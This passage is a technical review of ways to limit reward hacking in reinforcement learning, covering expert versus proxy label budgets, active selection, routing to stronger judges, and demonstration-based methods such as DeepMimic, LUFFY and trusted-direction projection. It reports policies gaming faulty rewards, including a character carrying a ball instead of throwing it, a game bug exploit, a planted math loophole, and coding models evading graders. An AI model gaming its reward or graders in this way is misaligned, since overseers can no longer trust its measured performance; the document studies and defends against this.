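Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets *quantity-dominant*. With $65, the developer cannot buy enough labels of either kind to finish training, and the model learns more from ten mostly correct labels than from one correct label. The largest budgets are *quality-dominant*, because the developer can afford enough expert labels to train the model fully and has no use for worse ones. Budgets in between fall in a *mixed* regime. Proxy labels are useful at first, but once the model has learned most of what it can from them, another dollar is better spent on an expert label. Someone with about a hundred expert labels is probably near the lower end of this regime.

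Searching for the exact optimum has little value, because very different mixes of expert and proxy labels did equally well at a budget of $1,025. One mix reached 82% with 421 proxy labels, which cost only $42, so nearly all the money went to the expert. Two variants of the method also reached 82% with 90% proxy labels, or about 540 expert labels and 4,850 proxy labels.

Putting two labeled examples in the prompt during training was a cheaper improvement. It raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget but made no difference on a $257 budget. It hardly mattered whether the prompt examples had expert or proxy labels, but the quality of the training labels mattered a lot, so expert labels should be used for training, and proxy labels are good enough for the prompt.

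The pattern changed little when Mallen and Belrose varied the price of proxy labels. Real price ratios can far exceed ten to one. If a specialist's comparison costs $20 and a model's costs a tenth of a cent, the proxy labels are practically free. The developer can collect them until they stop helping and spend the rest of the budget on the specialist.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers to reward hacking. First, the budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the proxy labeler. Second, the proxy labeler stands in for a cheap human rater, but it makes the mistakes of a small model trained to give the right answer, which differ from those of raters who like long answers.

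The other, more serious reason is that this is classification, where no policy is being optimized against the labels. A classifier is tested on a fixed set of questions, so a proxy error does harm in proportion to how often the relevant kind of question comes up. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own outputs, and training makes the overrated ones more common. The mix that gives the most accurate classifier therefore probably contains too few expert labels for a reward that will be heavily optimized.

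### Why larger models need fewer expert labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with models of different sizes. Between 256 and 1,024 expert labels were not always enough for Llama-3 8B, but they elicited most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

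A model cannot learn the contents of an exam from a few dozen labels. Mallen and Belrose note that after such brief training, models answered new and unrelated questions better than chance. The knowledge must have come from pretraining, and training on the labels mostly determined which of its abilities the model used. A larger model starts with more knowledge, so it needs fewer labels. However, the GPT-4o-mini result makes the effect of size look larger than it is, because that model had already learned to follow instructions and answered through its existing "yes" and "no" outputs, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new output layer.

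All of these models date from 2024, and today's models have learned much more. For questions with a correct answer that the model has already learned, very few expert labels may now be enough. But a model may not have learned an expert's preferences, or post-training may have obscured them.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found signs of the latter. They compared models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text, for preferred and rejected responses. On standard preference datasets, the average activations of the two groups differed even in pretrained models, and post-training generally widened the gap. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many backgrounds, the pretrained model separated the two groups, but the post-trained version did so much less or not at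 all. An expert with unusual standards may therefore need more labels to adapt a post-trained chat model than to adapt the pretrained model it was built from.

### The same trade-off with preference pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif also come closest to repeating the quantity-quality experiment for preference learning. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations, on 500 human-labeled pairs. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on those with DPO. The proxy labels are therefore extrapolated from the expert labels, not a separate source of judgments.

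On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe's policy won more often than a policy trained directly on the same 500 pairs for four of five models. With 500 test prompts, only the leads for a 14-billion-parameter model (47% to 29%) and a 3-billion-parameter model (41% to 30%) are clearly larger than chance would explain.

Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct method more human labels while keeping the probe at 500. Direct training overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for most models, and before 1,000 for one. This resembles the shift from the mixed to the quality-dominant regime. The label counts are also similar, though that may be a coincidence.

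The win rates call for some caution because the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, may be unreliable. In the same paper, Qwen 3 14B, a newer model of the same size, agreed with HH-RLHF's human labels only 47% of the time, no better than chance. If the judge was no more accurate, the win rates mostly measure the judge's own preferences. As a check, four human annotators compared 250 pairs of responses, and their choices pointed the same way as the judge's, but the sample is small given how unreliable the judge may be.

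DPO works poorly with wrong labels unless the loss allows for them, usually through label smoothing, which assumes that each label has some chance of being wrong. For the smallest model, the probe's policy lost 63% of its comparisons with a policy trained on all 50,000 human labels. With heavy smoothing, it lost 33%, mostly because more comparisons became ties.

Theory on how to split a labeling budget gives a similar answer for a simpler problem. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers two AI models that each guess an answer for free. A person charges one unit of money to say which guess is closer to the truth, and more to determine the true answer. Without a meaningful share of true answers, the final estimate does not converge on the right value, however many comparisons the person makes. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide more information for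 the money than true answers do. The paper aims to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly hedged language goes with politeness, so it does not address how much optimization pressure from a policy the estimate can withstand.

### Choosing the expert

So far "the expert" has been a single person who is right about everything. Real specialists are right about their specialty. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, modeled this by adding a reliability factor to the Bradley-Terry formula:

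$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A,B)\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliable a teacher is on a particular comparison (it is unrelated to the KL penalty). It is highest at the center of the teacher's field and falls off in a bell shape around it. Suppose A is better than B by two units of reward. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks A 88% of the time, while one with $\beta = 0.1$ picks A 55% of the time. A majority vote of about 140 labels at 55% accuracy would match a single label at 88%, but only if the errors were independent.

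The *expertise problem* is to choose both the teacher and the question without knowing any teacher's $\beta$. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much the choice of teacher matters, using four synthetic teachers and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. A standard algorithm learned a reward from the teachers' comparisons and trained on it. The walker's average final score was 259 when a random teacher answered each question and 890 when the most reliable teacher for that question answered. For the pole, the scores were 396 and 756, but that gap could be due to chance, since there were only five runs each and the standard deviations were above 330.

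These gains are an upper limit, because the program used each teacher's true $\beta$, which nobody can look up for real people. The model also optimistically assumes that $\beta$ is never negative, so even the worst teacher is only noisy, and enough labels would average the noise away. The proxy raters in the earlier example, who mostly preferred B to A, would need a negative $\beta$.

Some questions fall outside every teacher's expertise. For example, if one teacher knows about the start of a movement and another about the end, neither can reliably compare a start with an end. Choosing pairs of similar items avoided such questions and raised the score on the walker task to 950, but it lowered the score on the pole task to 580, possibly because comparing very similar items provides little information. A rule that balanced similarity against how much the reward models disagreed did about as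 well as any other on both tasks.

Two responses to the same prompt usually fall within one field, but a single response can span several. A report on a clinical trial, for example, needs both a doctor and a statistician to judge it. An overall verdict from either would be partly a guess, so it is better to ask each about the parts in their own field.

Later work tries to choose teachers without being told how good they are. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) picks the question whose answer has the highest expected value for later decisions. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tested a program that recommends conferences and can query several teachers. The program earned more reward when it could choose whom to query than when it got a random teacher. With a random teacher, it typically failed to find the best option. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement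 Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the conversation and the teacher together to reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward as much as possible. This produced better estimates than choosing only one of the two or choosing at random.

A budget of a hundred labels is too small to measure which specialists are good at which subjects. Distinguishing a 90% accurate specialist from a 70% accurate one at two standard errors takes about 30 labels from each. Measuring four specialists on four subjects would therefore take 480 labels, all on questions with known answers. A developer with only a hundred should rely on what is already known about the specialists, for example by sending cardiology questions to the cardiologist.

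### Uncertainty sampling against random choice

Active learning usually means asking for labels where the model is least sure. Mallen and Belrose tried this in the second stage of training by buying expert labels for the questions on which the model's probability was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% when questions were chosen at random. With three runs of each, that difference is about one and a half standard errors. At $1,025 there was no difference. At the other budgets in the table, the choice of questions could hardly matter, because the best mix had either no expert labels or no proxy stage to show where the model was unsure.

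Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found no benefit from the selection rules they tested. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, a second copy of Qwen3-8B graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. From a pool of about 100 stories, they chose five to ten whose expert reviews would help shape the grader's prompt. One rule chose the stories whose grader scores varied most over ten attempts. Another chose the stories where the grader and expert disagreed most about *advantage*, meaning how much better a story was than the average story for the same prompt.

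Neither selection rule produced a grader that agreed with the expert more closely than random selection did. Two prompts written from the same reviews differed more from each other than the selection rules did on average. The disagreement rule could not have saved any expert labels anyway, because the expert has to grade every story in the pool before anyone can rank the disagreements.

A two-point gain could be noise, so there may be nothing to explain. But the set-ups differ in ways that ought to matter. Mallen and Belrose trained the model on about 135 expert labels at a time, whereas Ye and Benton used a handful to write instructions. Any advantage from choosing labels well can easily be lost when writing the instructions. Mallen and Belrose also found that it hardly mattered whether the labels in the prompt were good or bad. Ye and Benton measured only agreement and did not train policies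 to compare the rules, so a small benefit after policy training remains possible.

The kind of uncertainty differs too. When a question has a correct answer, a model is unsure because it doesn't know that answer, and a label supplies it. A grader may instead be unsure about a story because the story is neither good nor bad. Opus's own scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100 between gradings, so another label on a borderline story partly reflects noise.

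Results with real people support the same conclusion. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that active selection often helped in simulated control tasks when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels. With labels from crowd workers, no active method did better than its random version. The paper suggests that the workers' preferences differed from one another. A model trained on labels from people who disagree will rightly be uncertain, and collecting more labels from them will not remove that uncertainty.

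The biggest problem with using uncertainty sampling against reward hacking is that the reward model is confident in its dangerous errors. In the earlier example, the reward model gives B an 80% chance of beating A, when the expert would give it 10%. Suppose there is a third type of comparison on which everyone, including the expert, is split evenly. Uncertainty sampling would spend the whole expert budget on this third type, where the reward model is already right, and none on A against B.

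### What happens when a policy is trained

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection while training policies with online DPO, in which a judge compares responses written by the current policy. The active method chose prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then response pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. Across tasks and judges, it won no more consistently than random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

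Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample of them is hard to improve on. Active selection did help in one unstable case, training Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random sampling collapsed, and their average scores on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, while runs with active selection kept their scores. The advantage was much smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used AI judges throughout.

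Other papers report better results. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that its selection rule consistently beat existing methods across several models and datasets. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria for designing experiments are a poor fit for preference data, and report that two new rules improve learning from the same number of labels. Weak results from older rules therefore do not prove that selection cannot work. But a developer with a small budget should prefer a new method only if it beats random choice on human labels after the cost of selection is included.

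The clearest success comes from the narrower problem of choosing which existing language model should answer each prompt. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) concentrate comparisons on the pairs of models whose relative merit is most uncertain, and they find the best model with far fewer comparisons than uniform sampling needs. This problem has only a few candidates, and they do not change in response to the labels, whereas a policy in training can always produce an output that nobody has compared.

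### Routing hard cases to a better judge

An expensive judge can also evaluate outputs during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 6,800 human-labeled pairs to estimate which response in a new pair is better and how much the pair differs from the training data. They sent only unfamiliar pairs to the strong judge, DeepSeek-R1. They did not send familiar pairs whose responses seemed close in quality, because a better judge cannot resolve a true toss-up.

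On RM-Bench, a test designed to catch reward models that reward style over substance, the reward model alone was right 68% of the time. Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge raised this to 82% when the pairs were chosen by unfamiliarity and to 77% when they were chosen at random. The gains for the trained policy were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no routing, 28.5% with random routing of about 18% of pairs, and 29.8% with uncertainty routing of a similar share. Random routing of 6% of pairs gave 26.5%, lower than no routing, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

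Routing is easier than active learning because the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's on each routed pair, so it helps even if it doesn't improve the reward model on other pairs. This probably explains much of routing's better record. But the benefit lasts only as long as the judge is called. The largest of these training runs made over 21,000 calls, which is possible with an AI judge but not with a senior doctor. Routing also leaves errors uncorrected when the reward model overrates a familiar kind of output, because such outputs aren't sent to the judge.

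*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends cases to people instead, before the policy trains. GPT-4o labels a whole dataset of pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's labels. It keeps the labels at the top, leaves out some of the uncertain pairs in the middle, and sends pairs near the bottom to people for labeling. At the very bottom, where the scores most strongly contradict the labels, it reverses the labels without human review. It then retrains the reward model with each human label repeated several times, and the process starts over.

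On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 90% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. A policy trained on the resulting data beat the starting model 58% of the time, against 52.5% with the same number of human labels placed at random and 56% with human labels throughout. The random baseline kept all the remaining AI labels, while the method removed doubtful ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the selection but stopped repeating the human labels and filtering the AI ones, five rounds of annotation raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. It reached 75.7% without any human labels. Much of the benefit must therefore come from giving the human labels more weight and removing doubtful AI labels.

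Six percent of HH-RLHF's roughly 160,000 pairs is close to 10,000 labels, which is more than a small expert budget would cover. The method also assumes that the AI labels are mostly right. For A against B, where 80% of the proxy labels are wrong, the labels at the bottom of the ranking would be the correct ones. An expert who checked them would discover the mistake, but reversing any of them automatically would add more errors. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top of the ranking, which is the right place to look for this failure.

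Expert labels can also guide AI judges directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the models that label new pairs are first given up to eight examples retrieved from a set of trusted labels, so one expert judgment can inform many proxy judgments.

### Placing a hundred labels

Which responses the expert compares also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* advises those with few labels to put more effort into each one, by generating several responses and having the rater find the best to use as the winner. Finding the best of $N$ responses takes $N - 1$ pairwise comparisons, so the best of eight takes seven. The paper gives a maximum of $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The advice is sound where an expert can spot the best at a glance, as with images. For long medical answers, seven separate comparisons are probably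 more useful than one best-of-eight label, if the developer keeps all seven as labels.

With a hundred expert labels, a reasonable plan is to use the first 50 on randomly chosen outputs from the policy that is about to be trained. If a certain kind of error affects a tenth of the policy's outputs, the chance that all 50 labels miss it is about half a percent, however confident the proxy is. The random sample also gives a fair estimate of how often the proxy agrees with the expert, unlike a sample chosen for difficulty.

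The second 50 labels can then go to the kinds of output on which the expert overruled the proxy. If A against B makes up a tenth of the comparisons, a random hundred would contain about ten of them, and the expert's 90% preference for A would have a standard error of 9 points. Labeling five of these comparisons in the first batch and 40 in the second would halve that error. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that spreading annotation over several rounds beat a single round by up to 4 points, but that very small rounds added little, and they recommend about two rounds. Because this plan allocates labels by the expert's verdicts rather than the proxy's uncertainty, it can find errors that the proxy makes with full confidence.

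## Adding demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Experts can also do a task themselves instead of judging attempts at it. The response or sequence of actions an expert produces is called a *demonstration*. It can contain something missing from all of the policy's own attempts, which comparing those attempts could not supply.

Robotics researchers added demonstrations to reinforcement learning long before anyone did so with language models, usually because their rewards were correct but hard to obtain. Reward hacking is a different problem, because the policy can easily obtain a reward that is incorrect. A method designed for hard-to-obtain rewards helps with reward hacking only if the demonstrations still affect training when the policy finds an exploit.

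### Rewards that random exploration misses

Suppose a robot arm earns a reward only for a finished tower of three blocks. An untrained arm moves at random and almost never grasps a block, so it has no successes to learn from. Engineers can add partial rewards for getting closer, but these need careful design and are themselves proxies for the finished tower.

Copying the expert is often not enough either. *Behavior cloning* trains the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. It is the robotics counterpart of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce given responses token by token. A small error can put the policy in a situation the expert never recorded, where it makes a larger error. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś, 2018) cites an example from Montezuma's Revenge, an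 Atari game with few rewards. The human players scored over 30,000 points, and the policy cloned from their games scored 575.

Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning works better than using either alone. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) gave a game-playing program a small set of human demonstrations for each of 42 Atari games. Over the first million training steps, it did better than a similar program without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. The other program needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

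### A fading weight

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen. They used 25 demonstrations per task. People recorded most of these in virtual reality, but the pen demonstrations came from a policy trained for a long time on a hand-designed reward.

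Training began with behavior cloning. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Reinforcement learning then continued with an update made of two sums:

$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{policy}} \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{expert}} \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\, w_k$$

$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max A$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an action, $k$ is the number of updates so far, and the advantage $A$ compares an action with what the policy usually achieves from that situation. The first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second makes the expert's actions more likely. Each expert action counts a tenth as much as the best action in the policy's latest batch at the start, and less than a hundredth as much after 52 updates. Rajeswaran and colleagues wanted the weight to shrink because the demonstrations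 are at least as good as the policy's actions early on, but could hold the policy back once it has caught up.

The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | 25 demonstrations, reward only for success | No demonstrations, hand-designed partial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 |
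| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

With neither demonstrations nor partial rewards, the hand never learned the first three tasks and took 322 hours to learn the fourth.

The policies trained with demonstrations also moved more like people and coped better when an object's size or weight changed. The comparison doesn't establish that demonstrations protect against hacking, because the rewards differed too. The policies without demonstrations trained on partial rewards, which may have encouraged their odd movements.

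### A value filter

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations. Some of these included mistakes such as dropped blocks, so the researchers did not want the policy to copy everything. They added this imitation loss:

$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\cdot\; \mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

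The first factor is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's action $a_i$. $Q$ is the value function, a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. The second factor, the bracket, is the filter. It equals 1 if $Q$ is higher for the expert's action than for the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore copies the expert only where the expert's action is estimated to earn more reward, and stops once it finds an action with a higher estimate.

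When only a finished tower of three blocks earned a reward, the method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% for behavior cloning and 0% for reinforcement learning alone. When each correctly placed block earned a reward, the method stacked four blocks 91% of the time, and the other two never did. The best success rate for six blocks was 32%, from a single training run that started some attempts partway through a demonstration.

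The filter contributed less than the imitation loss. It sped up learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) found that a filter worked worse than a gradually decreasing weight, and attributed this partly to errors in the value function early in training.

### Rewarding closeness throughout training

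Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to perform kicks, flips and throws from short recordings of human movement. They made closeness to the recording part of the reward:

$$r = 0.7\, r_{\text{imitation}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{task}}$$

The imitation reward is close to 1 when the character's joints, hands, feet and center of mass match the recording, and falls toward 0 as they diverge. The reward weights stay the same throughout training.

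Peng and colleagues also trained characters on only one of the two rewards to see what each contributed. The table shows how often each character hit its target.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throwing a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Without the imitation reward, the character achieved a 93% success rate by reward hacking. It learned to run at the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Adding the imitation reward lowered the measured success rate to 75%, but the character now threw the ball, as the animators wanted. Most of the paper's figures come from one training run each, but chance is unlikely to explain the change from running to throwing.

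The imitation reward is also a proxy, and the characters found ways to exploit it. In one test, Peng and colleagues always started the character at the beginning of a backflip instead of at random points in the recording. It scored 0.73, almost as much as the 0.79 it earned with random starts, but it made a small backward hop instead of flipping. When the researchers did not end an attempt after a fall, some characters lay on the ground and mimed the movements.

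### The same designs under a faulty reward

A small example shows how each design responds to an exploit. Suppose the task is to throw a ball to a target, but the reward measures only whether the ball gets there. The value function gives the expert's throw 0.80 because the throw sometimes misses, and it gives carrying the ball to the target 1.00 because that never fails. The last column is the sum of closeness and value, weighted as in DeepMimic.

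| What the policy does | Value | Closeness to the expert | Imitation under the value filter | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy throw | 0.30 | 0.6 | On | 0.51 |
| Copy of the expert's throw | 0.80 | 1.0 | Nothing left to copy | 0.94 |
| Improved throw | 0.95 | 0.9 | Off | 0.92 |
| Carrying the ball | 1.00 | 0.2 | Off | 0.44 |

The value filter works well for the clumsy throw, which it pulls toward the expert's. But it switches off for both the improved throw and carrying the ball, because their values are above 0.80. After that, only the faulty reward affects the policy, and it favors carrying.

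*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) uses a more cautious filter, which switches off the imitation loss only when the policy's action is better than the demonstrated one by a set fraction. With a fraction of 25%, the loss would stay on when the policy carries the ball, since 75% of 1.00 is less than 0.80, but it would also stay on for the improved throw. Carrying has a higher value than the improved throw, so any fraction that switches the loss off for the improved throw also switches it off for carrying.

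The DeepMimic reward does distinguish them, giving carrying the ball only 0.44 because it looks nothing like the demonstration. However, it also scores the copy slightly above the improved throw. Lowering the imitation weight from 0.7 to between 0.2 and 0.6 would rank the improved throw first and still rank carrying below the expert's throw. Such a weight exists here because the improved throw resembles the demonstration much more than carrying does.

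The fading weight gives some protection early on, but if the policy first carries the ball after 100 updates, an expert action has only 0.06% of the weight of the policy's best action. Exploits often appear late, so a schedule that reduces the demonstrations' influence during training removes that influence just when the developer needs it. In the medical-rubric experiment, for example, the stronger judge's score peaked only around step 240.

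A real example comes from Montezuma's Revenge. Garmulewicz and colleagues trained on 14 recorded games, weighting each expert action by

$$\big[\,\text{reward that followed in the expert's game} - V(s)\,\big]_+$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the value function expects the policy to earn from that situation, and the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. This is another value filter. Their policy averaged 27,052 points, leaving out games in which it exploited a previously unreported bug. In those it sometimes scored over 100,000, and once 804,900. A value function that has learned to expect such scores will set the weight on the expert's actions to zero. Garmulewicz and colleagues did not isolate the filter's role, so the result shows only that the 14 expert games did not prevent the exploit.

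A high score does not show whether a policy has found a bug or a better strategy. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), a policy beat its 71,500-point demonstration partly because a key reappeared after a delay, a feature of the game the researchers had not known about. The value function does not measure whether using such a feature is acceptable, so someone has to decide.

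Of these designs, only a permanent imitation term without a filter can keep discouraging an exploit. Two examples are the DeepMimic reward and a loss used by Hester and colleagues, which pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a set margin. This loss applies only to situations that occur in the demonstrations, so it offers no direct protection elsewhere. Nair and colleagues argue that it can make it impossible to improve on the expert, but Hester and colleagues' program still beat its best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games.

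Even an imitation term that stays in the reward throughout training prevents reward hacking only if the task reward has an upper limit. DeepMimic weights imitation at 0.7 and the task at 0.3, so an exploit can add at most 0.3 to the reward at each step, and it can't raise the total if it reduces closeness by more than 0.43. A game score of 804,900 would outweigh the imitation term at any reasonable weight.

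Fading weights and value filters mainly speed up learning. They may reduce hacking indirectly, by leading the policy to an honest solution before it finds an exploit. If that solution already earns the maximum reward, further training is unlikely to replace it with an exploit. But a learned reward model's score usually has no maximum and can keep rising as answers get worse.

The DeepMimic approach is also harder to apply to text than to motion. Joint angles give a sensible measure of how similar two throws are, but two excellent medical answers may have few words in common. Other methods avoid measuring similarity, either by aiming for the reward that the demonstrations receive or by learning the reward from them.

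### Expert solutions in language-model training

Language models have the same problem as the robot arm when they train on hard mathematics. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, addressed this with a method called LUFFY. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several solutions to each problem and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. LUFFY uses groups of eight, with seven solutions from the policy and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that serves as the expert:

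$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

The first three rows of the table show how this works with a reliable checker. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which LUFFY uses a faulty grader that scores the expert's solution 0.8 and an exploit 1.0.

| The policy's seven solutions | Advantage of the expert's solution | Advantage of the policy's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | +0.875 | −0.125 |
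| Four right, three wrong | +0.375 | +0.375 if right, −0.625 if wrong |
| All right | 0 | 0 |
| All exploit a faulty grader | −0.175 | +0.025 |

In the first row, GRPO without the expert's solution would give every solution an advantage of zero and learn nothing. As the policy improves, the expert's influence shrinks without any schedule. But the last row shows that this rule handles an exploit worse than the value filter does, because it trains the policy away from the demonstration instead of just no longer using it.

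A second part of the rule sets the weight of each token in the expert's solution, meaning how strongly the policy learns from it. In the basic version, the weight is proportional to $p$, the probability the policy already gives that token. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a ninetieth of the weight of one at 90%, although unfamiliar tokens are often the ones worth learning. LUFFY replaces $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the weight to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$. The two tokens then get almost equal weights, 0.083 and 0.090. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced the method for comparison, tried three values of the constant and also settled on 0.1.

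On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.1% with LUFFY and 45.5% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the same expert solutions gave 44.1%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave 48.2%. LUFFY helped most where the policy could not obtain a reward by itself. On a set of hard problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reward fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

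Yan and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, so their experiments provide little evidence about it. They argue that a checkable reward largely avoids the risk, though frontier coding models have found many ways around automatic graders. They also removed the KL penalty, which is the closest equivalent in language-model training to DeepMimic's permanent imitation term, at least when the starting model has been fine-tuned on demonstrations. Finally, they used 45,000 expert solutions, which is feasible when another model writes them but too many for a panel of senior doctors to write.

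Later methods vary how much of the expert's solution they use. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that give the policy only the beginning of an expert solution and let it complete the rest. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) needs only a few demonstrations, which is much closer to what experts can realistically supply. However, the weight on these demonstrations decays, so they would have little effect on an exploit that appears late.

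Demonstrations can also create a new way to cheat. According to *Hide to Guide* (2026), a policy that can read a full expert solution while it works may earn the reward by using the solution's contents instead of its own reasoning. The paper proposes hiding the parts of the solution that the checker tests for and leaving the method visible. With the same checker and reward, this outperformed both ordinary GRPO and training with full expert solutions. LUFFY avoids this problem because the policy never sees the expert's solution while writing its own.

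### Restricting updates to trusted directions

Two studies from 2026 target reward hacking directly by keeping training close to behavior the developer already trusts. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, start from the observation that hacking changes the direction in which training moves a model's weights. They compared the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

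Their method, trusted-direction projection, first trains the model on clean examples for a small number of supervised steps. For each weight matrix, it then finds the few output directions that account for most of the change. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the usual gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to those that mattered most in the clean training. The update discards everything outside these directions.

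Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using 24,379 mathematics problems with a planted loophole. They measured the true reward on separate problems without the loophole.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
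| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps. With two other methods meant to stabilize training, true reward collapsed more slowly but was also zero after two passes. The paper reports no separate hacking rate, so the gap between proxy and true reward has to serve as the measure of hacking.

The table may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Two passes probably take about 190 steps under the paper's batch settings, and the runs with five and ten directions began hacking at about step 200. Only the run with a single direction avoided hacking for all 400 steps. Restricting the gradient also slows learning in general, which could delay hacking whether or not the directions are trusted. A test with the same number of random directions would help to settle this. Still, the restricted runs did learn, reaching a higher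 true reward than ordinary training ever did.

Deng and colleagues do not report how many clean examples the method needs, which is the most important missing number for someone with a small expert budget. A hundred demonstrations might be enough to find one reliable direction, but they did not test this.

### Preserving behavior under the default prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the model as it was before reinforcement learning as their trusted source, so they need no expert. Developers often train a model with a fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before every request, such as one telling it to act as an expert programmer. Zhao and colleagues propose that a shared default persona influences the model's behavior under every system prompt, so a habit learned under one prompt can spread to the others.

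Their regularizer lets the policy change under the training prompt but penalizes changes under the default prompt, which has no system message:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{RL}}(\text{training prompt}) + 0.05\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{default prompt}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{default prompt})\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The ordinary KL penalty has the same form but applies under the training prompt.

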